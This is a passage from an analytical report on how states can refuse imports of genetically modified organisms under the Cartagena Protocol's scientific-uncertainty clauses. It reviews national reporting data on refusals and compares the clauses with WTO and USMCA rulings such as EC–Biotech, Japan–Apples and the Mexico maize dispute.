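The state can also extend the deadline, but it must tell the notifier by how long. The Protocol does not limit the length or number of extensions, so a government could abuse this power by postponing a decision indefinitely. The main check is Article 10(4), which requires the state to give reasons for every decision except an unconditional approval. This covers refusals, extensions and requests for information.

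Article 20(3) requires the state to post its final decision and a summary of its risk assessment on the Clearing-House. Other governments that receive an application for the same maize can then read both. Annex I also requires the company to report the result in later notifications.

### A well-reasoned refusal and a poor one

Suppose the company's survey shows that wild relatives grow within 200 metres of many fields and flower at the same time as the maize. Greenhouse crosses between the two have produced fertile seed. Nobody has tested whether wild plants with the inserted gene survive better or produce more seed than those without it.

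In a poor refusal letter, an authority might cite Article 10(6), declare that the effects of modified crops are unknown and therefore dangerous, and add that cheap foreign seed would hurt local seed companies. The letter contains reasons, and the Protocol sets no minimum standard for them, but refusing without a risk assessment breaches Article 15. The authority also identifies no particular harm and treats ignorance as proof of danger, despite the caution in Annex III. The remark about seed companies suggests that its real purpose is to keep out competition, which the certainty clauses do not cover.

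To justify a refusal well, a state would attach the assessment and follow its steps. It would identify the feared harm, that the gene could give some wild plants an advantage and let them crowd out others. It would cite the survey and the greenhouse crosses to show that the gene could reach the wild plants, and the sunflower experiment to show why it might help them. It would then explain that nobody can estimate the extent of the harm because there are no data on how well wild plants with the gene survive and reproduce. Article 10(6) describes this kind of uncertainty.

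The letter should also explain why conditions would not be enough. The obvious condition is a minimum distance between the crop and its wild relatives, but the survey found wild plants close to many fields. The authority could add that people cannot practically control gene flow between compatible species that grow together, according to a 2004 US National Research Council review cited by Hill and colleagues. The company might still propose a small trial under strict confinement, so the authority could refuse seed for general planting and invite a separate application for the trial.

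Finally, the letter could list the data that would lead the authority to reconsider. The Protocol does not require such a list, but it would make the refusal look less like a permanent ban, and the company would know what research to do.

Both letters would keep the maize out at first. The difference between them would matter if the exporting state challenged the refusal or the company asked for a review, because the authority would then have to defend what it had written.

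### Reviewing the decision

Under Article 12(2), the exporting state or the notifier can ask for a review if circumstances have changed in ways that may affect the risk assessment, or if more scientific or technical information has become available. The importing state must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons. If the company sent the results of two seasons of trials on 1 June 2029, the authority would have to reply by 30 August. It would not have to change its decision, but it could no longer justify it by citing a gap in the evidence that the new data had filled.

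Article 12(1) also lets the importing state review and change its decision on its own initiative, at any time, "in light of new scientific information" on potential harm. A state that had admitted the maize could therefore stop later shipments if researchers found the gene spreading among wild plants. It would have 30 days to inform the Clearing-House, and everyone who had previously notified it of shipments of that maize, of the change and its reasons. A change of government or public opinion would not be enough under this article, because it is not new scientific information.

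The Protocol does not set an expiry date for a refusal or oblige the importing state to look for the missing data. This gives the state more freedom than Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which allows only provisional measures. The burden of reopening a refusal falls largely on the exporter, which usually has more money for research than the state but may not think a small market is worth the expense.

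It is less clear how far Article 12 applies to grain. Article 12(1) refers broadly to decisions on intentional shipments, but Article 12(2) covers only decisions under Article 10, and Article 7 treats all of Article 12 as part of the advance informed agreement procedure. A state that regulates grain under its own law should therefore include a review procedure in that law.

### Guidance from the Parties, up to Yerevan

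Annex III is only about two pages long, and the Parties have argued for years over whether officials need more detailed guidance. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)* records that in 2012 the Parties commended progress on a general guidance document, on the understanding that it was not prescriptive and imposed no obligations. Experts then tested and revised it. Hokanson's *When Policy Meets Practice* reports that the Parties did not endorse the last version.

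The Parties then turned to narrower subjects, and in 2018 they set up a process for choosing topics that might need guidance. At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they welcomed voluntary guidance on organisms with engineered gene drives, which are genetic elements designed to spread through a population. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) report in *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed* that campaign groups thought the guidance was not precautionary enough. At the same meeting, in decision CP-11/7 (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024), the Parties told an expert group to list priority topics, "if any", for further guidance.

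*Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025) reports that the experts found seven topics that met the Parties' criteria. The topics included modified fish, algae and microorganisms, as well as the use of LMOs in centres of origin, the regions where a crop was first domesticated. This last topic would be directly relevant to a country with wild relatives of maize. Guatemala and Mexico, which are centres of origin for certain crops, strongly supported work on it.

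In October 2025 the Convention's scientific advisory body took up the list in Panama City. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 20–30 October 2025* (2025), Mexico, Norway, Switzerland, South Africa and several European Union members supported more voluntary guidance. New Zealand, Panama, Brazil, Zimbabwe and Malawi thought enough guidance already existed and wanted to concentrate on training and applying it. Lim, who writes for the campaign group Third World Network, identifies Panama as the main opponent of new guidance and reports that Brazil feared it would create trade barriers.

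The meeting did not settle the dispute. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), which came out of the meeting, was only a recommendation to the Parties. The whole proposal for up to two new guidance documents was in square brackets, as were the list of topics and the plan for a new expert group.

Another paragraph invited governments to share their experience of using risk assessment data from other countries. Bracketed wording would have recognised that the importing state must first evaluate such data and confirm that they are ecologically relevant and comparable. That wording would help the authority in the maize case, which mainly objects that the company ran its trials where no wild relatives grow. Even without it, Annex III already directs assessors to the environment likely to receive the organism.

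The Parties considered the 2025 draft in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted a negotiated decision on the risk assessment of LMOs. The CBD Secretariat's announcement of 31 October does not give the decision's terms. The draft proposed voluntary guidance, and none of its options would have changed Annex III, the deadlines or the duty to give reasons.

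## How often states have refused imports, and on what grounds

Nobody knows how often governments have relied on the certainty clauses. The Parties report on how they apply the Protocol about every four years, and the CBD Secretariat adds up their answers, but the reporting form covers only the kinds of decision a state has taken, not the reasons for them. If one state refused maize seed because its assessors found clear evidence of harm, and another because its assessors could not estimate the harm, both would report a prohibition, although only the second would need Article 10(6).

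The totals therefore show only how many states might have used Article 10(6) to refuse an import. They show even less about grain, because the form has no category for refusals under Article 11.

### Decisions on seed and other organisms for release

The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016) covers 124 of the 170 Parties at the time. Of these, 42 had received a notification about a living modified organism (LMO) meant for release, and 34 had made a decision on one, though the same document gives the latter figure as 30 a paragraph later.

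Eighteen Parties broke their decisions down by type. Five reported prohibitions, which made up less than half of the decisions by each of the five. Approvals with conditions were much more common. Ten Parties had issued only these, and another seven had issued them in at least half of their decisions.

So at most five of the 18 can have used Article 10(6) to refuse an import, though more may have used it to impose conditions, which it also supports. The total for the whole treaty could be higher than five, because 16 Parties had taken decisions but gave no breakdown, and 46 sent no report in time. The form also records shares rather than numbers, so a state that refused one application out of three looks the same as one that refused forty out of a hundred.

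Refusals were more common in the previous round of national reports than in the fourth. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012), nine of the 23 Parties that gave a breakdown had prohibited something, and three of the nine had prohibited everything they decided on. For the fourth round, the Secretariat's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) found that 15 Parties had taken decisions on release. Seven reported approvals with conditions, two reported approvals without conditions, and two reported prohibitions. After more reports arrived, the Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) counted three Parties with prohibitions among 145.

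| Round of reports | Parties covered | Parties that decided on release | Parties reporting a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2012) | 143 | 35, at any time | 9 of the 23 that gave a breakdown |
| Third (2016) | 124 | 34, at any time | 5 of the 18 that gave a breakdown |
| Fourth (2020 count) | Up to 94 | 15, in the reporting period | 2 |
| Fourth (2024 count) | 145 | 21 that approved at least one import | 3 |

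The nine in the last column cannot be compared with the later two or three, because the question changed. In the second and third rounds, Parties stated whether they had ever taken a decision. The fourth-round form, which is on the Biosafety Clearing-House, limits the question to the current reporting period, so a state that refused a crop in 2008 and had no later applications is no longer counted. The CBD Secretariat acknowledged that a similar change to another question may explain part of the fall in the notifications figure.

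The group of reporting states changed as well. The number of Parties that had ever made a decision on an import fell from 35 to 34 between the second and third rounds, which could not happen if the same states had answered accurately both times. In 2020 the Secretariat left out Parties that had not supplied comparable data in the second round. Of the 99 Parties that had sent a complete fourth report by then, 94 had also sent a second report.

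The fifth round of national reports will not make the trend much clearer. In answering question 27 of the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth National Report on the Implementation of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, states give the share of their decisions that were prohibitions and indicate whether they provided reasons, but they do not have to classify those reasons. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, a table of combined answers, covers 149 reports. But the Parties' official review of the Protocol includes only the 119 that arrived by the deadline of 28 February 2026, according to the Cartagena Protocol Compliance Committee's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026).

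The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) records that governments agreed a recommendation on that review in Nairobi in August, and that the review was due to go to the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan. The review's indicators, listed in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, measure things like laws, staff and risk assessments, but none counts import decisions or refusals. The number of refusals in the fifth round is available only from the answers to question 27.

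### Decisions on grain

More Parties have made decisions on LMOs for food, feed or processing than on LMOs for release into the environment. In the CBD Secretariat's 2016 analysis, 47 Parties had made decisions on the former. Of the 46 that reported how many LMOs they had approved, 24 had approved more than ten and six had approved none. Those six presumably refused or postponed every LMO they considered, but the reporting form does not distinguish refusals from postponements.

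The figure of 47 probably counts some European decisions more than once, because the European Union decides on grain for its whole territory but its member states also send their own reports. Belgium's fifth report, posted on the Biosafety Clearing-House, gives ten or more decisions on grain and refers to the EU's answer for the details. In the fourth round, 28 Parties reported at least ten decisions on the domestic use of such LMOs, and 19 remained when the CBD Secretariat excluded the EU's member states in 2024.

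### Missing records on the Clearing-House

Refusals are missing from the Clearing-House, although importing states must post their decisions there and give reasons for every refusal. When the CBD Secretariat compared the fourth national reports with the Clearing-House's records, it found that none of the three Parties reporting prohibitions had published any. Researchers therefore can't use the records to count how many refusals rest on uncertain evidence.

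Parties were not much better at posting approvals. Of the 21 Parties that had approved imports for release, 18 had posted no such decision for the period. Mexico reported 86 permits for environmental release, but the register held only one matching decision. Of the 33 Parties that reported decisions on domestic use of grain, 19 had posted none.

Some of the mismatch between states' reports and the Clearing-House records comes from misfiling. Officials sometimes left a box unticked, so searches for import decisions missed the record, and in at least one case they filed decisions under a catch-all heading. New Zealand reported that all its approvals were on the Clearing-House, but the Secretariat found none in the relevant category. Some states may also have reported permits issued without an import request, which could explain part of the Mexican figure. The Secretariat did much of the comparison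 by hand because the Clearing-House's new platform still lacked statistical tools.

States have long overstated what they post to the Clearing-House. In 2012, 15 Parties said they had declared there that they would follow the reduced procedure for grain in Article 11(6), but the CBD Secretariat found only two such declarations. In 2016, 24 Parties said they had posted at least some of their decisions on grain imports, but the register held decisions from only 18.

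Even a complete register might not contain every reason. In the third round, 22 Parties reported whether they had given reasons for prohibiting an import or attaching conditions to it. Twelve said they had always sent their reasons to both the notifier and the Clearing-House, and three said they had given none.

### What states wrote about scientific uncertainty

The form invites states to describe, in their own words, what they do when scientific certainty is lacking. This is the closest the reports come to addressing the certainty clauses, but the answers contain little detail. In the CBD Secretariat's summary of the third reports, only one answer about release deals directly with uncertainty. A Party from the group of Western European and other states distinguished releases with controls from releases without them, and wrote that "imposing controls is one method of managing scientific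 uncertainty."

Most of the other answers describe national laws, approvals or general bans. For grain, several Parties listed the maize and soybean varieties they had admitted. One African Party required milling before distribution for grain that had not been cleared for general use. The summary does not connect this precaution with uncertain evidence.

In the second round, some Asian Parties reported a lack of scientific certainty about the effects of LMOs, but the CBD Secretariat did not record what they decided as a result. Its summaries for 2012 and 2016 describe no refusal that a state expressly based on Article 10(6) or 11(8). However, the summaries condense more than a hundred reports into a few paragraphs, and the full answers may contain more.

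### Refusals of particular organisms

A few refusals appear in enough detail to compare with the clauses, although the Secretariat usually withholds the country's name. In the second round, an Asian Party reported that it had denied a request to import three modified maize varieties for poultry feed, which are the kind of organism that Article 11(8) covers. The Party said it had acted on risk assessments, but it is unclear from the summary whether the assessors had found a definite danger or had been unable to estimate the risk.

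A Party from Latin America or the Caribbean reported two applications to import modified soybeans. It accepted one and rejected the other, so it was not refusing modified soybeans on principle, but it is hard to conclude anything else about precaution from these decisions.

An African case from the first round looks closer to Article 10(6). The CBD Secretariat's *Revised analysis of information contained in the first national reports* (2008) describes a Party that received several requests for confined field trials and found every first submission insufficient. After asking for more information, it approved two trials with conditions, rejected one and was still reviewing another. But an incomplete application doesn't necessarily reflect a gap in scientific knowledge, since the applicant may have the missing data or be able to look them up. The same summary states that no African country had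 reported a decision on imports, so the rejection may not have counted as an import decision.

Another African Party authorised a test of a crop modified for therapeutic purposes, then withdrew its consent after an environmental impact assessment and ordered the plants destroyed. The state reversed its decision because of the assessment, which suggests that it had learned something about the risk. The clauses on lack of scientific certainty would matter only if it had learned that nobody could tell how large the risk was.

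### European bans on growing MON810

MON810 is a maize that produces its own insecticide, like the Bt maize in the monarch butterfly studies. In the second round, a Central or Eastern European member of the EU reported that it had banned the growing of MON810 and of Amflora, a potato modified for industrial starch. In the third round, an EU Party reported a ban on growing MON810 "based on the application of the precautionary principle".

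Both governments barred farmers from planting MON810 maize, but these bans did not by themselves stop imports of the kernels for animal feed. The first government used safeguard measures, which under EU law let a member state restrict a product that the EU has already authorised. The second cited a general principle and, at least in the Secretariat's summary, no article of the Protocol.

These are examples of governments using precaution against a modified crop, and exporting countries challenged similar European bans at the WTO. But the examples are weak evidence that anyone uses Article 10(6), because the EU told the Secretariat that it applies its own legislation instead of advance informed agreement, as the Protocol allows.

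### Zambia, Kenya and Peru

Zambia's refusal of modified maize as food aid in 2002, during a food shortage, is probably the most famous. The government doubted that the grain was safe. Although the decision concerned grain imported for food, Article 11(8) cannot have been its legal basis because the Protocol was not yet in force. Zambia was later one of the 19 Parties that reported, in the fourth round, at least ten decisions on the domestic use of LMOs for food, feed or processing.

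Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, soon after a French study linked a modified maize to tumours in rats. The journal withdrew the study a year later, and the ban lasted until 2022. It applied to modified food in general and was not a response to an application for one organism. The CBD Secretariat records that in 2016, while the ban was in force, Kenya approved applications for trials of MON810 maize and a modified cotton, using imported seed.

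Peru's congress passed a law in 2011 that put a ten-year moratorium on importing or producing LMOs for release into the environment, and later extended it to 2035. One purpose was to gain time to survey the country's native biodiversity. The reasoning resembles Article 10(6), because the state did not know enough about its own plants to judge how a modified crop would affect them. The legal form differs, because Article 10(6) concerns "the living modified organism in question", whereas a moratorium covers organisms that no exporter has yet proposed and no official has assessed.

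A government with such a law could still invoke the clause if an exporter did apply. It would have to assess the organism in the application and explain what was unknown about it, rather than rely on the law alone.

### Why so few refusals are on record

The simplest explanation for the low number of refusals is that most states have received few or no notifications. In the third round, 86 of the 120 Parties that answered had received no notification about an LMO for release during the reporting period, and another 23 had received fewer than five. In the fourth, only 19 of the Parties in the 2020 analysis had received any. Since decisions on release normally follow a notification, this alone would keep the number of refusals low. Even a few refusals could still matter, because a seed company that expects a country to refuse has little reason to pay for an application, and the reports don't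 record applications that were never made.

Blanket bans have the same effect on the count. Two African Parties reported full moratoria on LMOs in the second round, and another Party had banned their import since 2000. In the third round, one African, one Asian or Pacific and one Latin American or Caribbean Party reported a general ban on release. These states may have kept out more modified crops than any state that assesses crops one at a time, yet they may report no individual refusals. Their reasons also vary. One Western Party said it had a moratorium on the commercial use of modified plants because its population was unwilling to buy the products, a reason unrelated to gaps in the science.

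States that refuse imports seldom mention the Protocol because their officials normally apply national law. In the first round of reports, 21 per cent of respondents had already decided on imports for release under domestic rules. A refusal under such a law may depend indirectly on the certainty clauses, if legislators copied them or felt free to allow precaution because the treaty did. The reports don't allow us to measure that influence, which could be larger than the clauses' direct use.

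The effect of weak capacity is harder to judge, because it can keep LMOs out or let them in. A state with no working authority may never answer an application for seed, which keeps the crop out without a refusal. Grain shipments seem more often to arrive without any check. One Party from Asia or the Pacific admitted in the third round that soybeans had entered for food and feed without a proper risk assessment. Indonesia reported in the fourth round that importers of maize and soybeans did not apply for safety assessments because they did not regard their cargoes as modified.

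Many Parties are short of biosafety staff and money. In the fifth round, 136 of 149 Parties had qualified biosafety staff, but 84 of the 136 considered the number inadequate, and 44 Parties had no national biosafety budget. Only 64 Parties had all the necessary national measures in place. The Cartagena Protocol Compliance Committee concluded in June 2026 that progress on biosafety legislation had been limited despite its efforts. A country with few local studies has the best case under the certainty clauses that the evidence is insufficient, but it may lack the officials to write the assessment.

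Poor reporting is the main reason nobody can count the grounds for refusal, since the decisions that would contain them are not on the Clearing-House. It is a weaker explanation for the low number of refusals, because that number comes from the national reports, not the Clearing-House. States that were willing to report dozens of approvals had no obvious reason to hide their prohibitions, though some may have forgotten old ones or left the question blank.

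States with doubts may also usually prefer conditions to a ban. In the third round, conditional approvals made up at least half the decisions of 17 of the 18 Parties that gave a breakdown, which supports this possibility. Many of those approvals may have been for small, confined trials, where a state can learn about a crop at little risk. If states do respond to doubt with conditions, the certainty clauses could be shaping conditional approvals, but the reports do not separate the reasons for either conditions or bans.

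The low figure for release is probably due mostly to the lack of notifications and the use of domestic law. A government that now wants to refuse an import can find examples of states that banned modified crops and of states that cited precaution, but hardly any published refusal that applies Article 10(6) or 11(8) to a particular organism and could serve as a model.

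## Whether a refusal meets the WTO's rules on scientific evidence

A government that objects to a refusal can bring a case at the WTO, where a panel decides whether the refusal breaks the trade agreements. The Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law until December 2019, when it was left with too few members to sit. Its rulings remain the main guide to the SPS Agreement. No WTO tribunal has ruled on a refusal that relied on Article 10(6) or 11(8) of the Protocol, so any prediction of how one would rule has to draw on cases about other restrictions.

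The SPS Agreement lets an importing state defend a refusal in two ways. The state can show that a risk assessment and sufficient evidence support the refusal, which may then last indefinitely. Or it can show that there is too little evidence for such an assessment, and refuse for a limited time.

### Sufficient evidence and a risk assessment

Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement forbids WTO members to maintain a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except where Article 5.7 allows it (*Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*). Article 5.1 makes this duty more specific by requiring a risk assessment. *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement* (Amador Hasbun, 2009) reports that the Appellate Body treats every breach of Article 5.1 as also a breach of Article 2.2.

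The Appellate Body looks for a rational relationship between the evidence and the restriction, but the evidence does not have to be conclusive. A minority opinion from respected scientists can be enough. The assessors have to show that harm could occur, but they need not show that it will, express the risk as a number, or show that it exceeds some minimum level. A state may rely on an assessment by another government or an international organisation. It may also choose to accept no risk at all.

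The SPS Agreement sets a stricter standard for assessing pests and diseases than for assessing additives, contaminants and toxins in food. For these food risks, it requires an evaluation of the "potential" for harm to health, which the Appellate Body reads as a possibility. For pests and diseases, assessors must evaluate how likely the pest or disease is to enter, establish itself or spread, and the possible biological and economic consequences. Amador Hasbun notes that "some evaluation" of this likelihood is not enough.

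In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a case about European restrictions on modified crops, the panel read "pest" broadly enough to include modified plants that grow where they are not wanted or cross with other plants. A state that refuses maize seed because the inserted gene might spread therefore has to meet the stricter standard, while refusing maize kernels as unsafe food is easier to justify, at least on this point.

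The evidence must also address the particular risk. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European side cited general studies linking the hormones to cancer, but those studies did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated according to good practice. A general article about the dangers of modified crops would be equally weak support for refusing one kind of maize. In *EC–Biotech* the panel also did not accept reports by campaign groups as risk assessments.

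A refusal based on a sound risk assessment can still break WTO rules, because Article 5.6 forbids a measure that restricts trade more than the state's chosen level of protection requires. If a modified food could cause allergies in a small group of consumers, for example, Amador Hasbun thinks the state should require a label rather than ban the food. The exporter must point to an alternative that is reasonably available, restricts trade significantly less and gives the same protection. Milling grain at the port might qualify.

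Islam (2021) objects in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization* that the SPS Agreement treats scientific evidence as conclusive and ignores the limits of science. This criticism has some force against Article 5.1, since a new organism may pose a danger that scientists have not had time to study. It is weaker against the agreement as a whole, because Article 5.7 covers cases where evidence is missing.

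### The four conditions for a provisional measure

In *Japan–Agricultural Products* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 protects a measure only if it meets four conditions. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the state must base the measure on the available pertinent information. The state must then seek the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable period.

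That case shows how a state can fail the last two. Japan feared the codling moth, an insect that damages fruit, and required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry, nectarine and walnut that fumigation killed it. Japan suspected that the treatment might work less well on some varieties, but it had not looked for information to test this. It also had not reviewed the requirement in the nearly four years since the SPS Agreement took effect. The Appellate Body held that what counts as a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get. Japan could have obtained it fairly easily. A government waiting for field studies of several generations of wild plants could justify a longer period.

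In the 1998 hormones case, the Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, but held that the principle does not excuse a measure that otherwise breaks the SPS Agreement. Amador Hasbun reports that opponents of precaution see Article 5.7 as a loophole for imaginary risks, while supporters complain that it offers only temporary protection against biotechnology products, whose feared harms are long-term.

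### Uncertainty and insufficient evidence in *Japan–Apples*

In 2003 the Appellate Body ruled on another Japanese restriction on fruit. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, Japan required American apples to come from disease-free orchards surrounded by a buffer zone, and required several inspections and a chlorine treatment. According to the WTO's case summary of *Japan–Apples*, the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that Japan maintained these measures without sufficient scientific evidence. The evidence did not support Japan's fear that mature apples without symptoms would spread the disease.

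Prévost (2005) describes *Japan–Apples* as the first case on what counts as insufficient evidence under Article 5.7. Japan argued that the article should also cover unresolved uncertainty, where scientists have studied a question extensively and still cannot give a certain answer. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this reading and held that evidence is insufficient when its quantity or quality does not allow an adequate risk assessment under Article 5.1. Uncertainty that remains after such an assessment does not make Article 5.7 apply. The panel had found some 200 years of studies and practical experience of fire blight, so Japan could not claim a lack of evidence.

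Under this distinction, a biosafety authority may have insufficient evidence if nobody has studied how an inserted gene affects wild plants. If twenty good studies have found no effect, the authority has enough evidence, even though it remains uncertain whether another study would find one.

### How the certainty clauses compare with Article 5.7

The Protocol's certainty clauses cover a "lack of scientific certainty" only when it is "due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge". Like the WTO rule applied in *Japan–Apples*, they therefore do not cover every doubt. Japan's argument about apples would have been weak under the clauses too, because the uncertainty did not come from a shortage of research. The Protocol is thus considerably closer to the WTO's rules than the words "lack of scientific certainty" alone suggest.

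| Question | Certainty clauses | Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be missing? | Information needed to be certain about the extent of the possible harm | Evidence needed for an adequate risk assessment |
| What must support the decision? | For seed, a risk assessment under Annex III | The available pertinent information |
| Who must look for more information? | Nobody | The importing state |
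| When must the state review its decision? | For seed, when the exporter brings new information or circumstances change | Within a reasonable period, even if nobody asks |
| Who must prove that the conditions are met? | No rule | Panels have disagreed |

The remaining gap is that the Protocol covers a state that lacks the information to be certain how large the harm would be, whereas Article 5.7 covers one that lacks the information to assess the risk adequately. Article 5.7 is harder to meet because an assessment can be adequate and still leave a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose good studies show that a modified crop would reduce a wild insect population by between 5 and 40 per cent. The state could argue under Article 10(6) that the extent of the harm is uncertain, but a WTO panel would probably say that scientists had assessed the risk.

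The Protocol requires a state that refuses seed to carry out an Annex III assessment. At the WTO, an exporter might argue that this assessment proves there was enough evidence to assess the risk. But an Annex III assessment can conclude that nobody can yet estimate the risk, whereas the WTO's Article 5.1 requires an evaluation of likelihood and consequences. The authority should therefore state in its assessment which of these it could not evaluate, and why.

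The differences over research and review matter more in practice. A state that refuses seed and simply waits for the exporter's data complies with the Protocol but not with Article 5.7. For grain, the Protocol may not require a review.

The burden of proof is less settled. A complaining state normally has to present enough evidence to support its claim before the other side must answer. In *Japan–Apples*, the panel required Japan, the defending state, to show that it met the conditions of Article 5.7, and neither side appealed that ruling. The *EC–Biotech* panel reasoned instead that Article 5.7 gives members a right, so the complaining state must show that at least one condition is not met. The Appellate Body has given this view some support by calling Article 5.7 a "qualified exemption" rather than an exception, a term Lang (2008) also uses. A government would still be unwise to depend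 on the *EC–Biotech* view, and should record how it met each condition when it adopts the refusal.

### The European moratorium and the national bans

*EC–Biotech* is the WTO case closest to a refusal under the Protocol. In June 1999 the European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the WTO, stopped giving final approval to modified crops. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had announced that they would block approvals until there were new rules on labelling and tracing. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the general moratorium at the WTO, along with delays to individual applications and bans that six member states had placed on crops already approved at the European level.

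No European law had created the moratorium, but the panel found that it existed until at least August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedure, which the SPS Agreement forbids. It also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications. The European side argued that the science was complex and still developing. The panel replied that a government in this position could still decide, by refusing an application, approving it with conditions or for a limited time, or adopting a provisional measure if it met the conditions of Article 5.7.

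The WTO panel did not find that the moratorium breached Article 5.1, because it considered the moratorium a way of running the approval procedure, not a restriction that needed a risk assessment. The ruling on delay matters to states that follow the Protocol, because Article 10 of the Protocol sets no limit on how often a state may extend its deadline. Repeated extensions without a specific scientific reason could break the trade rules even if each one complied with the Protocol, so a timely refusal with reasons would be safer.

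The six member states, Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, had adopted nine bans on particular varieties of maize and oilseed rape. European scientific committees had assessed these crops before their approval and kept to their favourable conclusions after considering the member states' objections. The panel took the assessments as proof that there was enough evidence to assess the risks, so the states could not use Article 5.7. The states also had not produced risk assessments of their own that reasonably supported a ban, so the bans breached Articles 5.1 and 2.2.

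To defend the bans, the European side's lawyers therefore had to persuade the panel that their own authorities' scientific work was inadequate. Some trade scholars think the panel should have been more sensitive to the member states, since several of the bans followed a serious review of the original assessments. The panel did accept that a government might be justified in adopting a stricter measure than others if its risk assessment identified uncertainties or limits in the evidence. But the six states had not based their bans on such an assessment.

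The ruling is narrower than people often assume. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, whether they are "like" conventional crops under trade law, or whether governments may require approval before such crops go on sale. It also declined to use the Protocol in interpreting the SPS Agreement, and no party appealed the ruling.

An importing country is most likely to lose under this ruling if its own scientists have already found the organism safe. Its refusal is easier to defend if the only assessment comes from the exporter and concerns a different environment, because the SPS Agreement defines a pest assessment as an evaluation of the likelihood of spread "within the territory of an importing Member".

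### When new research unsettles old evidence

The Appellate Body returned to Article 5.7 in *Continued Suspension* (2008), a sequel to the hormones case. After losing in 1998, the European Communities commissioned new studies. In 2003 they adopted a permanent ban on meat from cattle treated with one of the hormones and provisional bans for five others. The United States and Canada disputed that these bans complied with the 1998 ruling and kept their extra duties on European goods.

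International experts had already assessed the risks of all five hormones, and international standards existed for four of them. The panel held that the evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings called fundamental knowledge into question. The Appellate Body rejected this test as too inflexible. It held that new research is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk, even if it does not overturn a whole field.

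Even where an international standard exists, the scientific evidence may be insufficient for a government that wants more protection than the standard was meant to provide, because that government may need answers to questions the scientists behind the standard did not ask. The *EC–Biotech* panel had considered the chosen level of protection irrelevant to whether evidence is sufficient, so the later ruling is more favorable to cautious governments on this point.

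The Appellate Body also said that a state must make its best efforts to seek information. The state must identify the gaps and how it plans to fill them, but it does not have to guarantee that the research will succeed. Still, the fact that more research is possible does not by itself make the existing evidence insufficient, and the gap must be temporary. If a government never tries to close the gap, the measure stops being provisional.

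These principles would have helped the six member states argue that newer studies had undermined the European assessments, but the states would still have had to identify those studies and show what each one put in doubt. *Continued Suspension* also gives precaution only limited support, because the Appellate Body never declared the provisional bans lawful. It reversed the panel's findings against them but said it could not complete the analysis itself.

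### Mexico's restrictions on modified maize

The most recent major ruling on modified crops came from a dispute under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), not from the WTO. In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that banned genetically modified maize in dough and tortillas. It also provided for phasing modified maize out of animal feed and industrial food after further studies, with no timetable. The United States challenged the decree under the USMCA, whose chapter on food and plant health resembles the SPS Agreement and borrows its definitions. Canada joined as a third party.

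Mexico defended the decree as a precaution. It had chosen to accept zero risk because Mexicans eat large amounts of maize every day and so are more exposed to any toxin in it. Mexico cited the proteins that modified maize produces and residues of glyphosate, a weedkiller often used on it. It also wanted to protect its native maize varieties and the farming communities that grow them. In much of this defence, Mexico argued that science had already demonstrated a danger, rather than that the evidence was too thin to assess one.

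On 20 December 2024 the panel ruled against Mexico. It accepted that a government may choose zero risk, but held that it must still base its measure on an appropriate risk assessment. Mexico had submitted a database of scientific materials "without any analysis of their contents". The database did not identify the hazards, estimate people's exposure to them or name the experts who had compiled it. Mexico had also not addressed the assessments its own authorities had made when they approved modified maize under earlier laws.

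The panel found other breaches because, without a risk assessment, Mexico could not show that its measures followed scientific principles, went no further than necessary or avoided excessive restrictions on trade. Critics object that the USMCA sets these duties out separately, in articles that do not mention risk assessment. The panel also ruled that the planned phase-out counted as a measure, although Mexico had not carried it out, because it sent "a powerful signal to the market". This departs from WTO practice, under which the rules cover a measure only once a member applies it.

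The US trade representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* reports that the United States won all seven of its claims. The American government presented the ruling as a finding that Mexico's measures had no basis in science. Global Issues' *U.S. Wins Controversial Ruling in GM Corn Dispute with Mexico* (2024) describes it more narrowly, as requiring Mexico to follow the USMCA's procedures for assessing risk. The narrower description is more accurate about what Mexico has to do. The panel did not find that genetically modified maize is safe for people who eat it every day, and a proper assessment could in principle support a new restriction.

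Mexico said that it disagreed with the ruling but would comply. It had 45 days to adjust its policies or face possible retaliatory tariffs (Mexico News Daily, 2025), and it withdrew the contested provisions in February 2025. President Claudia Sheinbaum had announced a ban on planting modified maize, which Congress added to the constitution in March. The ban protects native varieties from pollen but has little effect on the grain trade, so Mexico kept the part of its policy that cost the United States least. American maize exports to Mexico were worth $5.6 billion in 2024.

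The ruling does not bind WTO panels, but governments should treat it as a warning because the wording is similar. A collection of alarming studies does not amount to a risk assessment, and a government that will accept no risk must still explain what the risk is.

### The maize refusal before a WTO panel

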